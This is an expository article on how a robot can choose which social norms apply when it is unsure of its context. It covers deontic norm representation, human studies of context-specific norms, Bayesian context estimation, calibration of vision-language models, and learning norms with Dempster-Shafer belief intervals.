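# Choosing which norms apply when a robot is uncertain about its context

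## Why the right behaviour depends on context

People expect a robot that works among them to follow their norms, a community's rules about which actions are obligatory, forbidden or permitted. Most norms apply only in some contexts. People may run on a jogging path but not in a library, so a robot that cannot tell the two apart can make little use of a rule about running. The problem gets harder when a robot has rules for several contexts and cannot determine from its sensors which one it is in. Research on this problem draws on deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), the psychology of norms, decision theory and human-robot interaction.

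People switch between sets of rules with little effort. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, open with the example of a phone ringing in a library. Its owner whispers to the caller to hold on, leaves the library, and takes the call in a normal voice. Machines are worse at this. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, remarks that Google Assistant, which reads out the weather on request, does not understand why it should not do so to someone who is asleep.

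Suppose a delivery robot in a college building is at the door of a room, carrying a spoken message for someone inside. The people in the room are either on a break, when talking is fine, or in an exam, when everyone must be silent. The same desks and much the same people can be used for both within an hour. Speaking the message during a break would complete the robot's job, but speaking it at the same volume during an exam would break a rule that everyone in the room takes seriously.

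### Norms, operators and norm sets

In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a context, provided that enough members of the community follow it and enough of them demand that others follow it too. This demand separates norms from habits. Standing in line to order coffee is a norm because people insist that others do it, whereas putting milk in the coffee is only a widespread preference. Values such as fairness or dignity cover a wider class of actions than norms do, across many contexts.

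The second condition matters when the robot looks in from the door. Suppose it does so during a break, when everyone happens to be reading. The room will be silent, but there is no norm of silence, because nobody there would object to talking.

For the formal version, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, write a norm as

N = D_C A

where C is a context, A is an action or a state, and D is one of three operators: O for obligatory, F for forbidden and P for permitted. (Psychologists speak of prescriptions, prohibitions and permissions.) The exam supplies the norm F_exam speak, which amounts to O_exam silent, since to forbid an action is to oblige people to refrain from it. The break supplies P_break speak. Whatever is obligatory is also permitted, but the converse fails: the robot may speak in a break and may equally well keep quiet.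 Silence therefore breaks no rule about speech in either context. What a silent robot gives up in a break is the delivery that its users sent it to make.

The three operators are coarser than ordinary speech. Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* reports four studies in which people consistently ranked expressions of prohibition by strength, with "frowned upon" below "unacceptable" and "unacceptable" below "forbidden". These grades matter when a designer has to set a violation cost, a number for how bad it is to break a given norm.

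A norm set is all the norms that apply in one context. The exam's set covers more than speech, and usually includes norms about phones, notes and leaving one's seat. A robot that concludes it is at an exam should adopt the whole set.

### How closely people tie norms to scenes

Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, proposed that each context activates its own norms in the human mind. Two experiments then measured how specific those norms are to their contexts.

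In the generation experiment, 100 people recruited online each saw four pictures from a set of eight everyday scenes that included a library, a boardroom, a cave and a jogging path. They had 60 seconds per picture to type actions. Some people listed what one is allowed to do in the scene, others what one is not allowed to do, and others what one is supposed to do. The researchers then took the seven actions named most often for each scene and type of norm. On these lists, 95% of the required actions appeared for only one scene, and Sarathy and colleagues give 84% for permitted actions. In the 2017 paper's slightly different count, only five of 56 permitted actions recur in a second scene, so the exact percentage should be treated as approximate, but in both counts most permitted actions were specific to one scene. For example, the library list, which included reading, studying, sitting and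 checking out books, had no item in common with the jogging list, which included walking, running and talking.

People who name an action for one scene may also accept it in another, even if they didn't think of it there. To test this, the detection experiment had a further 360 people look at the same pictures and judge 14 actions per scene, one at a time. Seven actions came from the list for that scene and seven from the lists for other scenes. Sarathy and colleagues found that people who were asked whether an action was permitted accepted the scene's own actions 97.2% of the time and actions from other scenes 66.1% of the time. The gap was much wider in the library (99% against 43%) and narrower on the jogging path (99% against 75%).

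The 95% is less striking in light of these figures. People rejected about a third of the imported actions, although others had named them as allowed elsewhere, so context clearly makes a difference. But they accepted the other two thirds, so many permissions hold in more than one context.

People judge the same action differently in different rooms. In the detection data that Sarathy and colleagues used to test a learning program, 42% of participants said that one may talk in the library, and 100% said that one may talk in the boardroom. For walking, the figures were 91% in the library and 32% in the boardroom. A robot that averaged the responses across the two rooms would find majority support for both actions, and would wrongly talk in the library and walk about in the boardroom.

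Prohibitions seem less specific to context than prescriptions or permissions. *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) analysed a task in which 119 people named norms for different scenes. Among the ten most-named norms per scene, 87.5% of prescriptions and 82.5% of permissions were unique to one scene, compared with 48.8% of prohibitions. People were also poor at telling a scene's own prohibitions from ones taken from other scenes. They scored 0.50 for prohibitions and 1.44 for prescriptions on d', a measure of discrimination on which zero means no better than chance. They took about 1.5 seconds to confirm that one of the scene's own prohibitions applied, and about 1.1 seconds for a prescription.

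Malle and colleagues propose that people think of what they should do when they recognise a scene, but think of a prohibition only when they consider the act itself. Beaches don't need a rule against murder, which is prohibited everywhere, but some need a rule against nudity because other beaches allow it. If this is right, it suggests that a robot can load the required actions when it enters a context and check for prohibitions when it is considering a particular action. In their 2019 paper, Malle and colleagues argue for something close to this on computational grounds, because comparing every conceivable action with every stored prohibition could quickly become unmanageable. The check is easy for the robot at the door because speaking is the only questionable action it is considering.

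The experiments used pictures of places that anyone can tell apart at a glance, such as a cave and a boardroom. They show that people's norms differ between such scenes, but not how well people, let alone robots, cope when two contexts share a room and its furniture. Malle and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows what a context is or what makes two contexts the same, and they count this among the hardest problems in cognitive science.

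### What counts as context

For practical purposes, one can still list what makes up a context. Malle and colleagues (2019) list the place, the time, the type of event, the people present and their roles, and the agent's own role. At the door, the place is the same for the break and the exam, so the type of event determines which norms apply.

Researchers in human-robot interaction used the word "context" loosely for years. For *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions*, a survey published in the *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems* in 2026, Thompson, Candon and Vázquez (2025) searched 27,843 articles from 2012 to 2023. They found 320 that used the term "social context" or a close variant, and 58 in which it was prominent. Four of the 58 defined it. One defined it as the positions and velocities of the other agents, and another as the angle at which two agents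 approach each other. These definitions may be enough for steering through a crowd, but a robot with only this information could hardly tell an exam from thirty people quietly having lunch.

Thompson and colleagues define the social context of an interaction more broadly, as those attributes of the agents, their environments and the associations between them that influence the interaction. Associations include relationships such as teacher and pupil. The definition excludes details that do not affect the interaction, so if a robot's task is to knock down a tower of cans, the colour of the cans is probably not context. People who take no part in the interaction can still be part of its context. In one example, a robot guides a visitor to an office where two other people are working, and the robot and the visitor may lower their voices depending on whether those two are paying attention. The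 context also includes the norms of a location, which are soft constraints on behaviour, whereas safety requirements are hard constraints.

For choosing norms, it is more useful to define context narrowly, as the features of place, occasion and people's roles that determine which norms apply. A loud fan in the corridor is part of the social context in the survey's sense, because it influences the interaction (the recipient may not hear the message), but it doesn't affect whether the robot may speak.

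Recent datasets and benchmarks show how varied the relevant features are. In *Mind the Context* (2026), people rated nine robot actions, such as starting a conversation, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate) in 1,000 home scenes and 1,000 office scenes. Each image had about three ratings, which the researchers averaged. The average is convenient for training, but a score of 3 can come from three neutral raters or from a sharp split between them. *RobotEQ* (2026) ties norms to the robot's role and gives each role, such as teaching assistant, its own document covering communication style, privacy, timing and similar matters. At the exam, for example, an invigilating robot may announce the time, but a delivery robot must not announce anything. *RobotValues* (2026) separates what is visible in a household scene from background that a camera would not show but the robot needs to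 interpret its decision. An exam timetable is an example of such background.

Context can also change how much a norm matters without removing it. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) treats context as a set of weights on other aims such as safety, comfort and politeness. In its example of a hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, politeness still matters, but less than reaching the doctor.

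### Three kinds of doubt

Here, a robot is uncertain when its information leaves more than one possibility open. At the door, it can be uncertain about the context (is this a break or an exam?), the norms (is talking allowed in this kind of exam?) and the outcome (who will hear if it speaks?). Engineers can easily confuse these three kinds of uncertainty because each makes the robot hesitate.

A robot can be uncertain about its context even when it knows the norms and the effects of its actions. Suppose the college gives the robot a complete and correct rulebook, which permits speech in a break and forbids it in an exam. Suppose also that the robot can predict the effects of its actions perfectly: if it speaks, everyone in the room will hear every word, and if it does not, the message will arrive late. It still does not know whether it may speak, because the rules depend on the context, and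 neither the rulebook nor its predictions establish whether an exam or a break is under way.

The other doubts can also occur alone. A robot that knows it is in a library may still be unsure whether talking is allowed there. Participants in the detection experiment were divided on this too. The robot can record this doubt about a norm as a belief interval, which gives a lower and an upper bound on how strongly the evidence supports the norm. A robot may also know that an exam is in progress and that it must not disturb anyone, and be unsure only whether the candidates would hear it whisper to the invigilator.

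*LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, includes 11 episodes in which the researchers reversed the house rules and changed the scoring to match. They ran seven current AI models under both versions. In some cases a model followed both the original rule and its reverse, using both hands under one and a single hand under the other. This is evidence that models can adapt to rules they are told, but it doesn't show whether a robot uncertain about its context can work out which rules apply, because the models were given the rules.

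Doubt about the context also differs from a conflict of norms. In a conflict, as Malle and colleagues describe it, every available action violates at least one norm that applies in the context. The robot at the door can speak during a break or keep silent during an exam without breaking a rule, but it does not know which of the two sets of norms applies.

Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish ambiguity, vagueness and uncertainty. An instruction is ambiguous if it has several readings, and the instruction to deliver this message has only one. Vagueness concerns blurred boundaries, such as whether a whisper still counts as silence. Uncertainty is a lack of information, and it is either epistemic, when the agent is missing knowledge, or aleatoric, when it comes from chance in the environment. Their example of epistemic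 uncertainty is a robot told to fetch a toy car from under a table when it cannot see the car from where it stands. The sensible next step is to move and look. The doubt at the door is also epistemic, because what is going on in the room is already settled and the robot could learn more about it from a notice on the door, the time of day, or half a minute of listening.

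## Estimating the context from what the robot perceives

The robot's camera and microphone supply pixels and sound levels, but its norms are about exams and breaks. To connect the two, software first reduces the raw data to a few features, such as how many people are in the room, whether they are sitting and whether anyone is talking. It then converts these features into a belief over contexts, which is the probability the robot assigns to each possible context. At the door, the robot sees thirty people sitting at desks and hears nobody speak.

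### Bayes' rule at the door

Silence suggests an exam, but how strongly it does so depends on how common exams are and on how often people sit in silence during a break. Suppose the robot's records show an exam in progress on 2% of past visits and a break on the other 98%. The 2% is the prior, the probability of an exam before the robot looks in. Suppose also that everyone is seated and silent on 98% of visits during exams and on 18% of visits during breaks, when people may be reading or revising. Bayes' rule multiplies each context's prior by the probability of the observation in that context, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one:

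P(exam | silent) = (0.98 × 0.02) / (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.18 × 0.98) = 0.0196 / 0.196 = 0.10

The robot's belief that it is in an exam rises from 0.02 to only 0.10, even though the room looks much like an exam, because breaks are far more common. In 1,000 visits the robot finds 20 exams and 980 breaks. Nearly all the exams are silent, but so are about 176 of the breaks, so only one silent room in ten holds an exam.

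The calculation is shorter in odds. The prior odds of an exam are 1 to 49. Silence is about 5.4 times as likely in an exam as in a break (0.98/0.18). This factor is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much the observation favours one context over the other. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 1 to 9, or a probability of 0.10.

A scene classifier can give badly wrong answers if it uses the wrong prior. If engineers train it on equal numbers of exam and break pictures, it learns a prior of one half and returns 0.84 for the silent room. That answer would be correct in a building where half of all visits fell during exams. To use the classifier in this college, the engineers have to replace the prior it learned in training with the local one, which brings the answer back to 0.10.

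### Carrying the belief forward

The robot need not start afresh with every glance. Its belief after one observation serves as the prior for the next, once it has allowed for the time that has passed. Roboticists call this procedure a Bayes filter, and it alternates between two steps:

Prediction: b⁻(c) = Σ P(c | c′) b(c′), summed over all earlier contexts c′

Correction: b(c) ∝ P(o | c) b⁻(c)

Here b(c′) is the old belief, P(c | c′) is the probability that context c′ has since changed to context c, and o is the new observation. The sign ∝ means that the robot rescales the results so that they add up to one.

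Suppose the robot leaves the silent room to make another delivery and returns half an hour later. In that time, an exam ends with probability 0.49, and a break gives way to an exam with probability 0.01. Before the robot looks in again, its belief in an exam is therefore 0.10 × 0.51 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.06. After another half hour it would be 0.04, and it would eventually drift back to 0.02, because the earlier silence becomes weaker evidence about what is happening now. The robot also has to keep a separate belief for each room, since silence in this one is no evidence about the room next door.

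Waiting at the door carries the opposite risk. The camera delivers many frames a second, all showing the same silent people. If the software treats every frame as fresh evidence, it multiplies the odds of an exam by 5.4 each time, so three more frames raise the belief from 0.10 to 0.38, then 0.77, then 0.95. Yet the robot has learned almost nothing, since people who were silent a moment ago will probably still be silent whether they are sitting an exam or reading. The likelihood ratio for the next frame should account for what the robot has already seen, which makes it close to one. Another half minute of silence is stronger evidence of an exam, because somebody is likely to speak eventually during a break.

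Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AIRIS*, tested whether AI models wait for enough evidence. They stopped first-person videos partway through and asked 45 models what a person in the video was trying to do. Experts had marked the earliest moment when the intention was clear, and before that moment the correct answer was "insufficient evidence". Depending on the model family, 26% to 51% of answers to these early questions named a specific intention anyway. The benchmark concerns one person's intention, which is narrower than the type of event, but a robot that decides the type of event too early at the door makes the same mistake.

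The filter can also use what people tell the robot. *Language as a Sensor* (2026) treats a spoken description of a place as another sensor reading, converts it into a probability distribution over where things are, and updates that distribution as the robot explores. According to the paper, an overconfident reading can leave the robot worse off than ignoring the speaker would. The same can happen with contexts. Suppose a passer-by remarks that there is a test going on, and the robot assumes that people make such remarks nine times as often during exams as during breaks. Its belief that an exam is under way rises from 0.10 to 0.50. If the true ratio is only 1.8, because students often talk about tests that are over, the belief should have risen only to 0.17.

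### Calibration

A robot is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it turns out to be right. Among rooms where it puts the probability of an exam at 0.10, about one in ten will have an exam. Poor calibration matters because the robot will use these probabilities to choose an action.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a system's answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

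ECE = Σ (|B| / n) × |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|, summed over the bins B

Here |B| is the number of answers in a bin and n is the total number of answers. Suppose a robot gives 100 answers. It is 95% confident in 60 of them and gets 54 right, and it is 75% confident in the other 40 and gets 20 right. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.25, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.13.

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, applied this measure to vision-language models, which take in both images and text. They asked each model to state its confidence in its answers to questions about pictures, videos and diagrams. Most were overconfident, with an ECE above 0.25 on most tests. On questions about what a video shows, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 were almost equally accurate, at 74.9% and 74.6%, but their calibration errors were 0.225 and 0.073. Models such as o3 that reason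 with images as well as text were the best calibrated. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and none of the tests covered recognizing what kind of occasion a scene shows, so the figures are useful mainly as a warning against assuming that an accurate model is also well calibrated.

A system can also have a low calibration error and still be useless. A robot that gives every room a 0.02 probability of an exam is perfectly calibrated in this college, but it can't distinguish rooms with exams from rooms without them. Discrimination is therefore worth measuring as well. For confidence in answers, one measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

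*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested both measures on two models small enough to run on modest hardware. The models chose among four labels for each of 100 photographs of food, first clean and then degraded by blur, compression, glare and other faults. One model, Qwen2-VL, stated a confidence of about 0.9 regardless of the picture's condition, and in most conditions its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance. The probability the model assigned internally to the words of its answer separated them much better. On clean pictures, stated confidence scored 0.49 and internal probability 0.92, but the model got only one of the 100 pictures wrong, so this comparison rests on a single mistake. Under strong glare the scores were 0.69 and 0.91, which is more convincing evidence because the model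 made about 13 mistakes.

When Ferdous cut the brightness of the images to 15% and added noise, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, slightly below chance for four options. Its stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its internal probability by 0.06. A robot looking into a room with the blinds down could meet similar conditions. Ferdous recommends checking the quality of an image before passing it to the model, since neither signal reliably shows when accuracy has dropped.

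### Repairing the probabilities

The simplest repair is temperature scaling. A classifier produces a raw score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. Engineers divide the scores by a constant T before the conversion, choosing T so that the probabilities fit examples with known answers. A T above one makes the classifier less confident, and a T below one makes it more confident. The ranking of the options stays the same.

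Ferdous fitted T on clean pictures and obtained 0.5. With two options, this value squares the odds, so a confidence of 0.90 becomes about 0.99. The calibration error on clean pictures fell from 0.090 to 0.002, because the model's confidence there had been too low. In severe darkness the error rose from 0.650 to 0.756, because the correction raised the model's confidence in answers that were mostly wrong. Engineers who calibrate a robot in a bright laboratory could therefore make its confidence less accurate in a dim corridor.

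Unlike rescaling, training can change which answers a model is confident about. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reports a training method that cut the calibration error of Qwen3-VL models from 0.421 to 0.098 across thirteen benchmarks and made them slightly more accurate than the best competing methods did. The gains extended to benchmarks unlike the training data, which is encouraging because a robot will encounter rooms that were not in its training data.

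Another approach, called conformal prediction, leaves the probabilities unchanged and returns a set of possible contexts. *Seeing with Partial Certainty* (Xu, Kamat and Menassa, 2025) uses it to recognise rooms. The user picks an acceptable error rate α, say 5%. The system scores each example with a known answer by one minus the probability it gave to that answer, and finds a cut-off q that about 95% of these scores do not exceed. For a new room, it keeps every option whose score is at most q. If the new room comes from the same distribution as the examples, the probability that the set contains the right answer is at least 1 − α. At the door, a cut-off of 0.95 would keep any context with a probability of at least 0.05, so both the break and the exam would stay in the set.

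The guarantee applies only to the average over all rooms. Exams account for just 2% of visits, so a system could leave "exam" out of every set and still include the right answer 98% of the time. Engineers can prevent this by calibrating on exams separately, but they need recordings of enough exams.

Xu and colleagues tested their system on 1,504 rooms from a collection of scanned buildings, matching written descriptions to views from above. Taking the best match succeeded about 12% of the time. When the system could get human help on 15% of the rooms, conformal prediction raised the success rate to 31%, compared with about 19% when a language model listed the candidates itself. Finding the room a description refers to is a different problem from working out what people in a room are doing. The low success rate without help shows that a coverage guarantee cannot make up for a weak recogniser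 and can only make the sets of candidates larger.

### Contexts missing from the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the contexts on the robot's list, even when the true context is not on it. Suppose the robot looks in during a minute's silence for someone who has died, which is not on its list, and sees everyone standing silently with their heads bowed. This is rare in a break (say, one time in 1,000) and even rarer in an exam (one time in 10,000). Bayes' rule gives a 99.8% probability of a break, so the robot is almost certain that it may speak.

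Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 hides how poorly both contexts explain the scene. Before that step, the total probability of what the robot saw was about 0.001. A robot can check this total and treat a very low value as evidence of an unknown context. It can also add "something else" to its list of contexts with a small prior, but its designers then have to guess what the robot would perceive in such a context.

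Many systems check for unfamiliar scenes by distance instead. A neural network converts each image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. The robot stores the average vector, or centroid, of each group of known examples. It measures how far a new image's vector is from the nearest centroid, and if the distance exceeds a threshold D, it treats the scene as unfamiliar.

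Ayub and Wagner (2020) tried this on Pepper, a humanoid robot, in *What am I allowed to do here?* They drove Pepper to 10 locations at Penn State University in five categories: bathroom, classroom, library, office and kitchen. At each stop it turned its head for 20 seconds to record video, then predicted the category or declared it unknown, and a person typed in the right answer. (At one point the paper calls a scene new when the distance is below the threshold, apparently a slip.) Pepper kept the centroids and discarded the images. To avoid forgetting earlier categories, it generated artificial feature vectors around the old centroids and included them whenever it retrained its classifier.

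Pepper was right about four of the five locations in new categories and four of the five in known ones (80% each). With only five locations in each group, each result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. One of the new locations was also the first Pepper visited, when it had no stored scenes to confuse it with. The study is of historical interest as an early demonstration of a real robot learning scenes as it went. Pepper also asked its human partner about the norms of each place.

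The two bathrooms in the study looked very different, so with a small D the robot may treat the second as a new kind of place, while with a large D it may accept unfamiliar scenes as known. A deeper problem for choosing norms is that Ayub and Wagner's network had learned its features from a large collection of pictures of places, which suited it to telling a kitchen from a library. A classroom still looks like a classroom during a minute's silence, so distance would reveal the silence only if the features also captured what the people were doing.

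### Testing recognition and testing obedience

Current models follow stated household norms well. *LUDIUS* includes 100 scored episodes on context-specific norms, set in a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year. The best models, Grok 4.7 and Claude Fable 5.2, each pass 87% of them. When the house rules were reversed, for example to serve children before elders, 56 of the 57 passes under the original rules remained passes.

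The benchmark gives the robot the rules, the room it is in, and the identity of the speaker, so the robot doesn't have to work out the context from what it perceives. This is like handing the robot at the door a card that reads "exam in progress, no talking" and checking whether it keeps quiet.

Other benchmarks don't give the model the rule. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) showed models first-person videos and asked them to choose the most appropriate of five next actions and the best reason for it. On 1,853 questions, the best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right 53.7% of the time, while people scored 92.4%. Some mistakes clearly came from misreading the context. Gemini 1.5 Pro mistook one scene for a leg-press exercise and chose to help with the lift, and o3-mini, working from a text description, mistook housework for entertainment and missed that the women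 in the scene needed help.

These scores are now dated. GPT-4o, which got 39.8% on EgoNormia, passes only 37% of the LUDIUS episodes on context-specific norms, far behind today's best models. The breakdown of errors is still useful. Rezaei and colleagues examined the models' reasoning on 100 tasks and attributed over 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms and under 25% to perception.

The later benchmark *RobotEQ* tests whether models can judge if a robot's possible next action is proper in a pictured scene. It excludes actions that a model could judge without the picture, so a model cannot do well from general knowledge alone. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) compared text and images directly. GPT-4o was 98.75% accurate when it read about situations and 92.5% accurate when it saw them, although the test covered only five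 norms.

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to the robot's problem. It contains 550 simulated scenes in which a robot can reach an ordinary goal either by following an unstated norm or by breaking it, such as reaching a destination with or without using the crosswalk. Without any hint, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro together achieved the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. When the instructions stated the rule, the models followed it in 63.8% of trials. In scenes with a private room to avoid, compliance rose from 0.7% to 71.3%. The models could comply in most of these cases, but rarely recognized without a hint that a norm applied.

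Zhao and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro a written description of the relevant objects and people, with no mention of a norm, and compliance rose from 21.6% to 67.1%. Five general norms retrieved from a large database raised it from the same baseline to only 24.5%. People wrote the descriptions and chose what to put in them, so the result may not conflict with the finding in EgoNormia that perception causes few errors. A model may see every object in a scene and still miss the detail that matters for a norm, such as a name on a cup. The NormAct result suggests that a robot needs help picking out such details more than it needs a longer list of norms.

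### Contexts that a camera cannot tell apart

Better selection will not help when the image does not show the relevant fact. Thirty people writing in silence may be taking an exam or studying during a break. If a particular view is equally likely in both cases, its likelihood ratio is one, and by Bayes' rule the robot's belief should not change. A sharper camera or a larger model makes no difference, and even a perfectly calibrated robot should stay unsure.

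In some exams, the desks are further apart than usual, bags are piled at the front, or an invigilator walks between the rows. A robot that can recognise these details has more evidence than silence alone. But a short class test may have none of them, and students preparing for an exam may arrange a room to look just like an exam room.

The robot can get the remaining evidence only from outside the room. Suppose it can read the college timetable, which lists an exam here at this hour, and such entries are right nine times out of ten. The prior for an exam is then 0.90 instead of 0.02, and the same silence raises the robot's belief in an exam to 0.98, compared with 0.10 without the timetable.

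## Learning and storing norms when the context is unclear

A belief over contexts is useful only if the robot also knows which norms hold in each context. Communities write down few of their norms, so the robot has to learn the rest from what people say and do, and it will have better evidence for some than for others. It also has to learn while it is unsure of its context, so it may associate a norm with the wrong context.

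### Norms with a lower and an upper bound

To record how well the evidence supports a norm, Sarathy and colleagues attach a belief interval to the operator:

N = D_C^[α,β] A

Here α is the lower bound and β the upper bound, both between 0 and 1. They give five examples for a library:

- O_Lib^[0.9, 1] quiet
- P_Lib^[0.8, 0.95] reading
- F_Lib^[0.9, 1] yelling
- O_Lib^[0, 0.3] talking
- F_Lib^[0.3, 0.6] talking

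The middle of the interval is the robot's best estimate of whether the norm holds, and a wide interval means little evidence. This robot is nearly sure that it must be quiet, may read and must not yell. It is also fairly sure that nobody has to talk, but undecided about whether talking is forbidden. This indecision is consistent with the first norm only if a person can talk quietly, for example by whispering. The fourth and fifth intervals are both 0.3 wide, with middles of 0.15 and 0.45, although Sarathy and colleagues describe the fourth as narrow and the fifth as wider.

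The bounds come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a method of reasoning with incomplete evidence. The robot first lists the possible answers to a question, exactly one of which is true. This list is the frame of discernment. The robot then divides a total mass of one among sets of answers. Mass on a single answer is evidence for that answer, while mass on the whole frame is uncommitted. Two sums give the bounds for any set of answers A:

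Belief: Bel(A) = Σ m(B), summed over all sets B contained in A

Plausibility: Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A)

For the norm "silence is required", a robot might put a mass of 0.9 on "true" and none on "false" during exams, and leave 0.1 uncommitted. The belief is then 0.9 and the plausibility is 1, so the interval is [0.9, 1]. During breaks, it might put nothing on "true" and 0.7 on "false", and leave 0.3 uncommitted, which gives the interval [0, 0.3].

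The theory can also represent statements that leave several answers open. If a student says that people don't have to keep quiet here, silence may be optional or even forbidden, as in a discussion class. The robot can put mass on the set {optional, forbidden} without deciding how to split it between the two.

### Combining what people say

When two people comment on the same norm, the robot can combine their statements with Dempster's rule. Suppose one student says silence is required, and the robot rates the statement 60% reliable. It assigns 0.6 to "true" and leaves 0.4 uncommitted. A second student, whom it rates 50% reliable, says the opposite, so it assigns 0.5 to "false" and leaves 0.5 uncommitted.

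The rule multiplies each mass from the first student by each mass from the second and assigns the product to the intersection of their sets. "True" receives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, "false" receives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 stays uncommitted. The rule discards the remaining 0.30, where the students contradict each other, and divides the other masses by 0.70, which gives an interval of [0.43, 0.71]. If the students had agreed that silence is required, the interval would have been [0.80, 1].

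Discarding the contradiction can erase the second student's dissent. If the robot treats the first student as completely reliable, the interval becomes [1, 1]. Designers can prevent this by leaving a little mass uncommitted for every speaker. The rule also assumes that the statements are independent, so a robot that hears the same remark twice must count it only once.

*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) applies Dempster's rule to norms that people teach in sentences, such as a norm about eating on a bus. For each norm, the system keeps separate evidence about how people evaluate the action and how common it is. A direct instruction names one evaluation, so its mass always goes to a single answer, and the paper notes that Dempster-Shafer theory then comes close to ordinary probability. The theory's ability to assign mass to a set of answers matters more for vague or partial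 statements.

### Learning one observation at a time

Sarathy and colleagues' five-step learning algorithm estimates the intervals for a group of norms that share a context and an operator, such as six permissions in a library.

1. List every combination of true and false for the norms. Six norms have 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Put all the mass on the whole list, so that every norm starts at [0, 1].
2. Take the next source, which may be a visitor, a librarian or a sign. Record whether it endorses each norm (1), rejects it (0) or leaves it open. Give the source a weight for its reliability, including how reliably the robot has identified the context.
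3. For each norm N, work out how far the new data d support it:

   Bel(N | d) = Bel(N ∩ d) / [Bel(N ∩ d) + Pl(d \ N)]

   Pl(N | d) = Pl(N ∩ d) / [Pl(N ∩ d) + Bel(d \ N)]

   Here d \ N is the part of d in which N is false. After a plain yes both values are 1, and after a plain no both are 0.
4. Mix the new values with the old ones:

   Bel_new(N) = p₁ Bel_old(N) + p₂ Bel(N | d)

The algorithm updates plausibility in the same way as belief. The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to one and determine how quickly new evidence displaces old. The algorithm repeats these updates for every source, then stores the final belief and plausibility as α and β.

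If p₂ is always 0.01, each yes or no shrinks the interval to 99% of its previous width, so after 100 answers the width is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. If 42% of the answers are yes, evenly mixed with the noes, the interval ends at about [0.27, 0.63]. If all 100 people had said yes, the interval would be just as wide but would run from 0.63 to 1. The width therefore depends on the number of answers and the chosen weight, and disagreement among people affects only the interval's position.

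The algorithm can learn from behaviour as well as answers. Sarathy and colleagues suggest that a robot can count a quiet person in a library as endorsing the norm of quiet. But if everyone happened to be reading during a break, the robot would learn a norm of silence that does not exist. Keeping separate records of evaluation and prevalence, as in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, would help, because the robot would count silence only as evidence of prevalence and treat a frown at someone who speaks as evidence of evaluation.

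### Two agents walk from a library into a boardroom

Sarathy and colleagues then simulated what happens when a learner is unsure where it is. Two agents observed behaviour in a library and then in a boardroom. The observations came from people's yes-or-no answers in the detection experiment. The first agent always knew which room it was in. The second was unsure around the threshold between the rooms, so it counted what it saw there towards the norms of both, to different degrees.

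| Permission | Share of people who agree | Agent sure of its context | Agent unsure at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 0.42 | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 1.00 | [0.62, 1.00] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the library | 0.91 | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking in the boardroom | 0.32 | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
| Drinking in the library | no data | [0, 1] | [0.29, 0.89] |

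For talking in the library, the second agent's interval is narrower than the first's (a width of 0.21 against 0.37), but it doesn't contain the true value of 0.42. Its midpoint is 0.68, so the second agent would conclude that talking is probably allowed. The first agent's midpoint is about 0.46, so it would conclude that talking is slightly more likely to be forbidden. The second agent also narrowed its interval for drinking in the library without any data on it, while the first agent correctly stayed at [0, 1].

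The error extends beyond this one norm. The simulation covered eight norms, one for each of four actions in both rooms. For all eight, the first agent's interval contains the share of people who agree. The second agent's interval does so for only two, though three of its six misses are by 0.03 or less.

A short calculation comes close to the second agent's result for talking in the library. After 100 library answers, the interval is about [0.27, 0.63]. The next 50 answers come from the boardroom, where everyone says that talking is allowed. With the same weight of 0.01 per answer, the old interval keeps a weight of 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61 and the new answers get the other 0.39, which moves the interval to about [0.56, 0.78]. Both bounds rise because the boardroom answers are all yes, and the interval narrows because the algorithm counts those answers as evidence about the library.

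Sarathy and colleagues expected the unsure agent to be less certain about its norms, but they also expected its intervals to narrow because it would use the threshold observations twice. For the norms that both rooms share, the narrowing was the larger effect. Doubt about the context can therefore corrupt the norms a robot learns while making it more confident in them. These are single simulated runs, so they don't show how often or how badly this would happen to a real robot, but the cause is arithmetic rather than chance.

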